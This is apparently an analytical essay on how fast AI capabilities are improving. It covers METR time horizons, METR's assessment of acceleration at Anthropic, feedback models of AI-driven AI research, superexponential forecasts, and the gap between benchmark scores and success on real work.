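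Claude Mythos Preview seemed to be a larger step. Epoch AI's September data have no score for it, but Anthropic had scored it on its own version of the ECI, which METR calls the AECI. Todd used the close relationship between Anthropic's index and METR's horizons to predict that the model would have a 50% horizon of about 40 hours and an 80% horizon of about 6 hours. The 80% figure would have meant six months of progress in two months.

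METR later estimated time horizons of at least 16 hours at a 50% success rate and about 4 hours at 80%. The 80% horizon was a third below Todd's prediction but more than three times that of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's index had correctly indicated a large improvement but probably overstated its size.

A single large improvement can be a one-time jump or the start of a faster trend, and we can tell which only from later models. After a jump, models should continue to improve at the old pace from a higher level. The blogger thezvi writes that Anthropic's public models alone are consistent with a jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace.

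A rough calculation from Epoch AI's public scores gives a similar result. The best Claude models gained about 13 points a year between February 2024 and September 2025, then about 19 points a year until June 2026, which is 1.4 times as fast. Without the last model, Claude Fable 5, the later pace would be about 16 points a year, or 1.2 times the earlier one.

The overall frontier sped up even less over those months. It rose by 15 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-5 Pro in October 2025, and by 18 from there to Claude Fable 5. The later pace would be much higher only if it included the record of 174 that Claude Fable 5.2 set in November, which would raise it to nearly 22 points a year, about 1.5 times the earlier pace. That figure relies on one model and on comparing two editions of the index.

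### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Outsiders normally can't check whether unreleased models change this picture. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an exception. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and saw benchmark scores for internal models, along with data on training, computing power and staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR staff held about 15 interviews and that METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models.

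METR estimated that scores on the AECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. By that estimate, Anthropic had achieved in one year what would have taken about two at the earlier rate. Several related estimates came out within a few weeks.

| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | at least 1.5 times |
| System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | about 1.7 times |
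| METR, with unreleased models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR, models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement for Anthropic | around 2 times, possibly 1.3 or 3 |

System cards are the technical reports that Anthropic publishes with its models. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 comes from thezvi. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the figure for Claude Haiku 5.5 and reports that METR's estimate was higher because it included models that Anthropic hadn't yet released. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* identifies three such models, which finished training between July and October 2026.

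These extra models are the main evidence against a single jump. In *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a LessWrong user redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as the earlier one also fit the data quite well. So some of METR's 1.9 may come from a jump that won't repeat, but METR's data seem to rule out a jump with no change of pace afterwards.

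dprkay gives METR's recent trend as 29 points a year, which would put the earlier pace at about 15. The best public Claude models gained 13 and then 19 points a year on Epoch AI's index. If the two indices use comparable units, they agree fairly well about the earlier period and disagree about the recent one. The unreleased models could account for the difference, as could Anthropic's internal benchmarks, which Anthropic may pay more attention to than Epoch AI's when it trains its models.

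Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave METR a wider range, starting at 1.1, which seems a better guide to the uncertainty than the 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate of 1.4 for all developers suggests that Anthropic's speed-up is larger than the industry's. According to Bot Mutiny, METR says this could be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. If the earlier figures were too low, part of the twofold speed-up would disappear.

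METR lists other reasons why its estimate could be too high. The AECI concentrates on tasks whose results are easy to check, and Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. The estimate could also be too low, because some growth rates had risen further in recent months and because the AECI has sometimes underestimated growth in models' real-world effects.

Readers can check very little of this because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. METR acknowledges that the public must rely on its judgement more than is ideal, and that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued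 that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would help other companies go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised a separate analysis by Anthropic.

METR's report is good evidence that Anthropic's pace increased, because independent researchers saw the data and the company accepts the general finding. It is weaker evidence for the factor of two. For the industry as a whole, a further speed-up since late 2025 seems likely, but too small for public scores to confirm yet.

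### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training computation didn't cause the speed-up at Anthropic. It attributes most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80%, to the company's use of AI in its own research, but calls this estimate very uncertain. It thinks other causes probably played a large part when the speed-up began in late 2025.

Some of the evidence for AI's share comes from informal polls of Anthropic's staff, in which users of the best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, according to Infobae. People answered with little effort, and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

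Three months earlier, Anthropic had given a lower figure. Benzinga (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's August Risk Report, AI had significantly sped up the company's research but had not yet doubled its speed. Anthropic added that it had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests were becoming saturated.

The private version was closer to METR's view. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two. It also reports that Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown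 calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Anthropic's and METR's figures measure different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. METR's 1.9 covers the whole increase in pace, whatever caused it. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, it raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier level, which is still below two.

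But the baselines also differ. Anthropic compared its research with what it would be without AI, whereas METR compared it with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, when Anthropic's researchers already used AI. If AI had made them 20% faster on average in that period, its total effect by October 2026 would be 1.2 times 1.7, or slightly more than two.

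## Growing inputs and feedback from AI research

If AI causes most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic, each new model helps the company build the next one sooner. But AI progress was steady long before models could do much research, because developers used far more computing power, or compute, every year. Either growing inputs or feedback can produce the same curve for years. The curves would differ once inputs stopped growing, because only strong feedback could then keep progress from slowing.

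### Linear progress from exponential inputs

Suppose a model's ability C rises by a fixed amount b each time its training compute T grows by a factor of e, about 2.7:

C = a + b·ln T

If compute grows exponentially, so that T = T₀·e^(g·t), then

C = a + b·ln T₀ + b·g·t

This is a straight line with a slope of b·g. Each step in ability takes 2.7 times as much compute as the last, but the steps come at regular intervals because compute grows exponentially. Since the ECI rises roughly in step with the logarithm of the time horizon, growing inputs could produce both the ECI's straight line and the exponential growth in METR's time horizons without any feedback.

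The idea that compute has predictable returns comes from scaling laws. Researchers at OpenAI described them for language models in 2020, and Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised them in 2022 with a model called Chinchilla. The laws predict a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the part of the loss that training can reduce by about the same percentage.

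These laws describe loss, not ability, so they don't establish the formula above. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites more direct evidence. Across many orders of magnitude of training compute, the ECI has risen roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, by about 6.5 points for each factor of e, or 15 points for each factor of ten.

There is little evidence that this still holds. Since 2024, developers have published little about their training compute and almost no scaling laws for reinforcement learning, which became much more important in that time.

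### How fast the inputs are growing

Developers also learn to get more from the same compute. Algorithmic efficiency, A, measures this. If a new method reaches a given ability with a third of the compute, A has tripled. If ability depends on the product A·T, the slope of the line becomes b times the sum of the growth rates of A and T.

Cunningham and colleagues collected other researchers' estimates of how fast these inputs grow.

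| Input | Growth per year | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of notable models | 4–5 times | Few data since 2024 |
| Computing capacity of all AI chips | 3.3 times | Includes chips that run finished models |
| Efficiency of pretraining (the first, largest stage of training) | 3 times | Another study gives 1.5 times at small scale and 2.5 at the frontier |
| Efficiency of the whole training process | 3.5 or 10 times | The two estimates conflict |
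| Staff at leading AI companies | 2–3 times | Not all of them are researchers |
| AI companies' revenue | about 3 times | Investors, not customers, fund much of the spending |

Cunningham and colleagues found no time series of the companies' total research spending. Compute prices have fallen rapidly while wages haven't, so a budget is also hard to convert into an amount of research. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a November 2026 post on the blog Noahpinion, cites an analysis by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the one before. The logarithmic formula predicts this, unless prices and efficiency improve fast enough to compensate.

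With compute growing 4.5 times a year and efficiency 3 times, the formula predicts 6.5 × (ln 4.5 + ln 3), or about 17 ECI points a year. Epoch AI has measured 14 a year since September 2024. The two figures are close, but the prediction depends on the assumed growth in efficiency. It would be 12 points if efficiency grew 1.5 times a year and 25 if it grew tenfold. Unless efficiency grew much more slowly before 2024, the formula also gives about 17 points a year for that period, when the ECI rose about 8 a year.

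The slope of 6.5 may also be too steep for this purpose. Models with more compute were mostly newer, so they also had better algorithms. Unless the estimate corrects for this, the slope already includes part of the gain from algorithms, and adding efficiency separately counts that part twice.

### What happens if spending slows

Compute grows because companies spend more and because each dollar buys more. If budgets stopped growing, compute would grow only as fast as prices fell. The next table assumes, for illustration, that a dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute each year. The last column treats 5 ECI points as roughly one doubling of the time horizon.

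| Scenario | Compute per year | Efficiency per year | ECI points per year | Doubling time of the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current growth continues | 4.5 times | 3 times | 17 | 3.5 months |
| Spending stops growing | 1.4 times | 3 times | 9 | 6.4 months |
| Efficiency slows as well | 1.4 times | 1.5 times | 5 | 12 months |

Progress slows in the last two rows but doesn't level off. Treating the lower slope as a plateau would be the same mistake as expecting the higher slope to last forever.

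The third row is plausible because many algorithmic improvements work best at large scale. If researchers find such improvements only by training ever larger models, less compute would also mean slower gains in efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers may instead have looked for methods that suit large scales because compute was growing. If it stopped growing, they might look for different ones.

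Compute growth seems likely to slow eventually. Training compute has grown faster than the total capacity of AI chips, so at current rates the largest training runs would take up a growing share of that capacity. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* cites Epoch AI's work on bottlenecks that might slow compute growth around 2030. Local opposition is another obstacle, and according to Cunningham and colleagues it stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

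### Rating points in computer chess

Chess programs have a longer history of improving steadily as their inputs grew exponentially. In the early 1980s, the computer scientist Ken Thompson had versions of his chess machine Belle play each other at different search depths. Looking one half-move further ahead added roughly 200 Elo points but required examining perhaps six times as many positions. That is 2.6 doublings of compute, so each doubling added nearly 80 points.

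If compute doubles every two years and a program gains 80 Elo points per doubling, its rating rises linearly, by 40 points a year. Its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially, because each 80-point gain multiplies them by about 1.6.

At greater depths, however, programs gained fewer points from each doubling, partly because strong programs draw more of their games. A logarithmic rule fitted to the early results would have overestimated the gains from later hardware.

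Software improved as well. IBM's Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second when it beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. In 2006, Deep Fritz beat Kasparov's successor, Vladimir Kramnik, on an ordinary personal computer that examined about 8 million positions a second. This improvement didn't require feedback, since Deep Blue couldn't help engineers write Deep Fritz.

### When improvements compound

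AI models can help engineers write code and run experiments, so a better model may speed up work on its successor. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) starts from a common equation for this kind of feedback:

dA/dt = k·A^r

Here A is an AI model's capability or efficiency, dA/dt is how fast it improves, k sets the overall pace, and r sets the returns. When r is 1, doubling A doubles the speed of improvement.

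The time needed to go from A to 2A is proportional to A^(1−r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the last.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 times | Linear |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | Quadratic |
| 1 | The same | Exponential |
| 1.12 | 0.92 times | Hyperbolic, infinite on a fixed date |
| 1.5 | 0.71 times | Hyperbolic, infinite sooner |

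When r is between 0 and 1, better models speed up research, but not enough to keep the percentage growth rate constant. So feedback alone doesn't imply exponential growth, let alone an explosion.

Economists relate r to how research works:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ is usually below 1 because adding researchers leads to more duplicated work. A positive β means ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. With a fixed number of human researchers, any positive β makes percentage growth slow down.

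Now suppose AI models do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and A is their efficiency. Doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so L grows in proportion to A and r becomes 1 + λ − β. Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β. If λ were 0.6, a β of 0.4 would give an r of 1.2, while a β of 0.9 would give 0.7. Garicano and Imas conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, but this alone doesn't rule out acceleration, because the additional researchers could make up for it.

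Ord finds that growth can also be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite. For example, the equation dA/dt = A·ln A gives double-exponential growth, which is finite at any given time. The time it takes to build each generation of models also limits growth. If that time can't fall below one month, there are at most twelve generations a year, and a finite number of finite improvements can't add up to infinity. Ord expects a superexponential period to end when developers can't shorten this time any further.

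*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) separates the speed of progress from the strength of feedback. Raising k makes progress faster but may leave it just as far from sustaining itself. Feedback can also become strong enough to sustain progress before any acceleration is visible on a chart. In the same model, a group of developers who share improvements can have self-sustaining growth even if none of them would have it alone.

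### Whether the loop is strong enough

Cunningham and his eight co-authors define acceleration as self-sustaining if it would continue with no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers and training compute. They estimate the strength of the feedback loop by multiplying three numbers:

strength = return to research × gain in research effort per ECI point × ECI gain from efficiency

Acceleration sustains itself if the product of three numbers is greater than 1: the effect of one more ECI point on research productivity, the return to research, and the effect of efficiency on the ECI. The estimated return to research is about 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The effect of efficiency on the ECI is 6.5, assuming efficiency raises the ECI as much as compute does. One more ECI point would therefore have to raise research productivity by more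 than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

They estimate that the actual gain is about 9% a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did in February 2025, when studies hadn't shown that AI clearly made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers later reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which is 9% a point when compounded over 16 points. The loop's strength is then about 0.56, so it would have to be nearly 1.8 times as strong to sustain itself.

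A loop of 0.56 would still have a large effect. In this model, a 1% gain in efficiency leads to another 0.56%, which leads to another 0.32%, and so on. The gains add up to 1 / (1 − 0.56), or 2.3 times the original gain. With constant returns, capability growth would speed up until it was 2.3 times as fast as without feedback, then stay at that rate. METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace has nearly doubled is therefore compatible with a loop too weak to sustain itself.

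Reasonable changes to the inputs can put the estimate above or below the threshold. If efficiency grew tenfold a year instead of threefold, with the same growth in research effort, the required gain would fall from 15% to about 7%, and the estimated 9% would exceed it. But Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high. METR's survey of technical workers found gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain would be about 4% per point. Total research output also rises by less than engineers' speed does, because research needs computing power for experiments as well as labour.

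In a note for METR (2026), two of the authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. A feedback loop below the threshold still seems more likely for the period the calibration covers, but that period ends with models from the first half of 2026. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

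A loop that passes the threshold could later weaken. AI may speed up only some parts of model development, leaving the rest as a bottleneck. Some parts also have little room to improve. For instance, if a program uses 50% of a chip's capacity, using all of it would at most double the program's speed.

An experiment with NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as quickly as possible, showed how returns can diminish. AI agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements, at an estimated cost of $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The experiment covered a single optimisation task, so it is weak evidence about AI research as a whole.

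*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises the wider debate. Naam argues that AI can automate only short pieces of research, that each gain in capability will bring a smaller speed-up, and that faster progress will need exponentially more compute and money. He saw no sign of acceleration in September, before METR published its findings about Anthropic. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replies that AI research resembles mathematics, where models improved from unreliable addition to research-level problems within about three years. He thinks persisting and searching for many easy improvements will work in both fields. The NanoGPT result is some evidence against that, at least for the agents in the experiment.

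The Indian Express reports that METR saw no evidence at Anthropic of significant bottlenecks to further progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But a pace that has doubled once may either double again or settle at the new level, as it would with a feedback loop of 0.56.

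### The AI Futures Project's superexponential curve

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, uses a model in which time horizons can grow faster than exponentially even without AI speeding up research. In the model, each doubling of the horizon can be harder or easier than the one before. If research continues at a constant pace, each doubling takes d times as long as the last, where d is a parameter of the model.

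With a first doubling of T₁ months, n doublings take

T₁·(1 + d + d² + … + d^(n−1)) = T₁·(1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d)

If d is below 1, dⁿ shrinks towards zero, and infinitely many doublings take only T₁ / (1 − d) months. With a first doubling of 4 months and a d of 0.92, the horizon would become infinite after 4 / 0.08, or 50, months. In terms of the growth equation, d equals 2^(1−r), so 0.92 corresponds to an r of about 1.12.

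The table starts from a horizon of 16 hours and counts 2,000 hours as a year of work.

| d | 5 doublings (3 months of work) | 10 doublings (8 years) | 20 doublings (8,400 years) | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 15 months | 21 months | 26 months | 27 months |
| 0.92 | 17 months | 28 months | 41 months | 50 months |
| 1 | 20 months | 40 months | 80 months | never |
| 1.08 | 23 months | 58 months | 183 months | never |

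After three doublings, the curves for d = 0.92 and d = 1 are less than one month apart. Measured horizons are far too imprecise to reveal such a gap, so past data provide little information about d, even though the later forecasts depend heavily on it.

With the AI Futures Project's default settings, changing d from 0.92 to 1 moves the forecast date of superintelligence from July 2034 to after 2045. With parameters chosen to produce an early date, changing d from 0.85 to 1 moves it from December 2027 to November 2034. Kwa warns in a note for METR that d alone can move the forecast date of the first AI model that fully automates coding to anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

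### Whether general AI needs an infinite horizon

The main argument for a d below 1 is that a general AI model would have an infinite 80% horizon, because it could complete any task that people can, however long, at least 80% of the time. An exponential never reaches infinity, so if such a model ever exists, the horizon must at some point have grown faster than exponentially. Kwa considers this a good argument.

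There is also an intuitive reason to expect later doublings to be easier. Going from one hour to ten might require a worker to learn how to plan, check results and recover from mistakes. A worker who can already do these things over one year may need few new skills to do them over ten.

Whether the horizon must become infinite depends on why models fail. If they fail because long tasks are too difficult, a capable enough model could have an infinite horizon. But if each step carries even a tiny risk of a mistake that the model can't repair, the horizon stays finite unless that risk keeps falling during the task. METR's longer tasks have more steps and are more difficult, so its data don't show which cause of failure matters more.

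Another difficulty is that METR bases task length on the times of people who succeeded, and almost nobody succeeds at very ambitious tasks. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem after about seven years of work, but other skilled mathematicians had failed for centuries. An AI model that completed half of the tasks that took successful people ten years might outperform every human. It could then count as general AI with a finite horizon, which ordinary exponential growth can reach.

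The argument also doesn't establish when doublings would start getting shorter. Horizons could double at a steady pace for another decade and speed up only near the end, whereas a constant d of 0.92 makes every doubling shorter from the start. The argument isn't a reason to expect general AI sooner, either. Someone who expected it at a ten-year horizon and now thinks it requires an infinite one has added a requirement, so they should expect it later than they did before, unless they have separate evidence that the doublings are getting shorter.

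## Whether performance on real work follows the benchmark trend

Forecasts that extend METR's trend to months or years of work assume that AI models will improve at ordinary jobs as fast as they have improved at test tasks. METR's researchers listed five differences between their tasks and real ones, and Witkin starts from that list in *Against the METR graph*. A program scores every METR task, so success can't depend on a judgement that only a person could make. The model never has to cooperate or compete with anyone. Few tasks limit resources such as money, few penalize a single mistake, and the test environment hardly changes unless the model changes it.

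Lee adds that tasks at work often depend on other tasks, that goals can change during a project, and that people may disagree about whether the result is good. A benchmark task to fix a bug comes with tests that define a correct fix, but a programmer in a company may first have to find out whether the reported behavior is a bug, and a careless fix could delete a customer's data.

Human completion times differ too. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knows the project may need much less time, so a model with a two-hour horizon can't necessarily replace two hours of that person's work.

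### Constant and widening gaps

Suppose horizons on real work are shorter than benchmark horizons by a constant factor g. They still grow exponentially with the same doubling time, d, but they reach any given length later:

delay = d·log₂ g

If time horizons double every 4 months and are eight times shorter on real work than on benchmarks, real work lags the benchmark trend by three doublings, or 12 months. Even a hundredfold gap would mean a lag of only about 27 months.

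The gap widens if horizons double more slowly on real work than on the benchmark. If they double every D months on real work and every d months on the benchmark, the gap doubles every 1 / (1/d − 1/D) months, which is 12 months when d is 4 and D is 6. The next table compares the two cases.

| Year | Benchmark horizon | Real work, constant gap | Real work, doubling every 6 months | Gap in the slower case |
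|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 h | 1 h | 1 h | 8 times |
| 1 | 64 h | 8 h | 4 h | 16 times |
| 2 | 512 h | 64 h | 16 h | 32 times |
| 3 | 4,096 h | 512 h | 64 h | 64 times |

Both real-work series start at one hour and grow exponentially, but after three years one has reached about three months of work and the other less than two weeks. However large the gap is, determining which series is right requires at least two measurements of it, made at different dates with the same definition of success.

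### Messier tasks and stricter judges

METR rated its tasks of a minute or longer on 16 kinds of messiness and found that AI models did worse on the messier ones. Witkin points out that no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and thinks METR should have made this its main result. Those models are from early 2025 or earlier, and the messier tasks may also have been longer, which would explain part of the difference. In its original paper, METR also found that models improved at a similar pace on the messier and cleaner halves. This suggests that the gap between the two is constant, but only for tasks that a program can score.

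METR's *Research Update* (2025) also looked at what automatic scoring misses. Researchers judged by hand whether AI-written code was ready to use in its intended project, checking its core function, tests, documentation, formatting and general quality. The code often worked but still needed more effort before anyone could use it. The study covered only 18 tasks from two projects, so it is better evidence that a gap exists than of its size.

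A larger study, METR (2026), used outside judges. According to The Decoder, four programmers who maintain scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written changes to those projects. The changes were attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks by models from mid-2024 to late 2025. METR sent the maintainers only changes that passed the benchmark's tests and counted the others as rejected. Since maintainers sometimes reject good human code as well, METR also had them judge human-written changes and adjusted for how often they rejected those.

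After that adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected about half the AI changes that passed. daily.dev reports that the average acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below the benchmark score, for reasons including poor code quality, damage to unrelated code and failures of the main function. METR doesn't regard this as a fundamental limit, because the models had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a human programmer would.

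If maintainers rejected half the passing changes at every task length, a model that passed every test would still have only half its work accepted. Its 50% horizon for accepted work would not grow, however long the tasks it could pass. Growth would depend on how fast the rejection rate fell. The study found some sign that acceptance was improving more slowly than benchmark scores, but this was one of its weaker findings.

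METR's November 2026 update shows a similar contrast. Faisal reports that horizons on checkable tasks were still doubling about every 3.6 months, while no model met METR's standard on work that required judgement. Because every model failed, we can't calculate a growth rate for that work or tell how close models are to meeting the standard.

Some real projects have an automatic score, such as the contest to speed up NanoGPT's training, in which AI agents soon stalled. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains how METR estimated the largest budget at which an agent still achieves more than human labour would for the same money. The estimates for six models ranged from $0 to $3,300. At METR's assumed wage of $150 an hour, $3,300 buys 22 hours of human work, which isn't far from the best models' time horizons on METR's tasks. Cost and task length measure different things, so this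 only loosely supports the benchmark.

### What OpenAI's and Google's own data show

In November 2026 Naam compared benchmark trends with figures from inside OpenAI and Google DeepMind. By Naam's calculation, AI models succeeded 80% of the time on research tasks about 9 minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. Naam found that benchmark-based estimates of these task lengths were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI, and that the original AI 2027 scenario's forecast was more than 100 times too high.

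Multiplying back gives benchmark estimates of about 6 and 9 hours. Naam derived these horizons from ECI scores, counting every 5 points as a doubling, rather than from METR measurements. The longest 80% horizon METR had measured by May was about 4 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, which is 27 times Google's figure and 15 times OpenAI's. Newer models may well have longer horizons, but part of the reported gap depends on how Naam converted scores to horizons.

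Another part of the gap may come from whose working time is used as the measure. Naam notes that an expert in the field can be up to ten times as fast as the programmers METR timed. If the companies' estimates refer to such experts, only a factor of three or four remains unexplained. Naam also accepts that exponential growth would soon make up for a constant gap. With a doubling time of 4 months, a factor of 33 is a delay of 20 months. Naam's more important claim is therefore that the gap is widening.

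Google has published figures for only one period, so this claim depends on OpenAI's. OpenAI's first report, *Research acceleration*, appeared in September 2026. OpenAI used an AI agent to judge whether its coding agents had succeeded at what researchers asked, and excluded unclear outcomes. People had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

The second report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), came out in November. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* describes the report's figures as the share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention. Naam mentions that OpenAI had changed its method, so the two reports don't form one series.

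| Estimated human time | Success in March | Success in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These four numbers are enough for a rough calculation with METR's formula, if 2.8 and 5.7 hours stand for the two groups of tasks.

| | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | about 50 min | about 2 h 15 min | about 5 months |
| 80% horizon | about 13 min | about 16 min | about 19 months |

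OpenAI's internal version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Over seven months, that corresponds to 1.9 doublings of the benchmark horizon. The 50% horizon on OpenAI's own tasks went through 1.4 doublings, so the ratio of the benchmark horizon to this one grew by a factor of about 1.4. The 80% horizon went through less than 0.4 doublings, so the corresponding ratio nearly tripled.

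Naam's claim concerns the 80% horizon, for which the evidence is weaker than it looks because the calculation extends a curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of 15 minutes. Rounding in the published percentages alone means that this horizon could have been anywhere from 9 to 17 minutes in March and from 13 to 21 minutes in October. The 50% horizon is much closer to the length of the measured tasks, and its doubling time is between about four and six months when rounding is taken into account.

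The 80% horizon is also sensitive to tasks that nobody could complete. Suppose 15% of requests are impossible because they are too vague or the tools are broken. A model must then succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, but on only 59% of them to reach 50%. If 20% of requests were impossible, it would have to succeed on all the others to reach 80%. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for impossible tasks and tool errors, but the size of the adjustment is uncertain.

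Researchers may also have delegated different kinds of work in October than in March, and Infobae (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that this may explain part of the improvement. Agents succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor a training run but only 25% of requests to write code for running finished models. If these were the only two kinds of request, and monitoring rose from one-fifth of them to two-fifths, average success would rise from 36% to 47% even if the agents had not improved. The measured improvement could also be too small, if researchers responded to better agents by giving them harder tasks of the same length.

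OpenAI's data therefore support a large gap between benchmark performance and performance on real work, and somewhat slower growth on real work. The data cover only seven months, which is too short to tell whether progress on real work has stopped being exponential. OpenAI could settle whether the gap is widening by giving old and new models the same sample of real requests.

### Witkin's objections to the human times

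Witkin considers the human completion times a more serious flaw than the unrealistic tasks. METR based these times on 286 successful attempts at 97 tasks in the HCAST suite, or about three per task. It recruited most of the participants through its employees' professional networks and paid them by the hour, so those who worked slowly earned more. They could also earn bonuses for speed, which would have weakened the incentive to work slowly.

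In a note on limitations, Thomas Kwa (METR, 2026) responds to this kind of criticism without naming Witkin. Adding random errors to the human times barely changed the trend, and task lengths in the suite span a factor of about 10,000, or 13 doublings. If METR had overestimated the length of long tasks by a factor of two relative to short ones, it would have counted one doubling too many out of 13, and its doubling time would be about 8% too short. This answers the criticism well for the trend since 2019, but less well for the last year or two.

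It doesn't answer Witkin's other objection, that models may have memorised some solutions. About a third of the full HCAST suite had public solutions, and newer models could have seen more of them. Even so, leaving out METR's public tasks lowered the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by less than one doubling. Witkin's conclusion that the benchmark shows almost nothing of substance seems too strong, because none of these errors is large enough to explain the growth in horizons from seconds to hours. But they make the benchmark a poor guide to how many jobs AI models can do.

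### Marcus's objection to the 50% bar

When METR published its result for Claude Mythos Preview, some commentators said the model had exhausted METR's tasks. Marcus replies in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that this is true only at a 50% success rate, which he calls a low bar, and that plenty of room remains at 80% and more at 95%. He sees unreliability as the main problem with generative AI, and a chart of 50% horizons can't show whether that problem is going away.

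METR agrees that some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. It has too few tasks to measure horizons at such high success rates, but expects them to grow about as fast as its 50% and 80% horizons have. This is a reasonable guess for METR's tasks, but OpenAI's data give some reason to doubt it for real work, where the 50% and 80% horizons may be growing at different rates.

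METR also explains what a 50% success rate means in practice. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Users who learn which tasks a model can do will therefore succeed more than half the time.

How much failures matter also depends on how much work it takes to check the output. Infobae describes a survey at OpenAI in which 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024, even though agents still failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks. A researcher can often discard a bad result and try again, but a company that sends the output straight to customers can't. Marcus is right about uses like the company's, but a 50% horizon is still informative when the user can check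 the output and retry.

### Revenue, adoption and software releases

Hanania, who cites one of Naam's charts in reply to a critic, writes that people who see AI as a normal technology prefer market indicators. These avoid the problem of unrealistic tasks, but they depend on many things besides what AI models can do.

OpenAI's revenue growth looks exponential so far. Sherwood News's *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026) gives annualised revenue of $6 billion in 2024 and over $20 billion in 2025. The Business Times's *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* put it above $40 billion in August 2026. If the first two are year-end figures, revenue doubled about every seven months, half as fast as METR's recent time horizons. In late September, Axios's *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026) cited unnamed sources for a figure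 of nearly $70 billion. Revenue would have had to grow by about three-quarters in under seven weeks to reach that, so the two reports may not have counted the same thing.

A company's revenue could triple without a better model if three times as many customers signed up, or stay flat despite a better model if competition forced prices down. Use of AI can also grow faster than its success at tasks. The median OpenAI researcher's daily use of agents, valued at list prices, rose by 62% between September and October. Marcus compares a projection that Anthropic will have $2 trillion in revenue in 2030 to expecting a baby that doubled its weight in four months to keep doubling until college.

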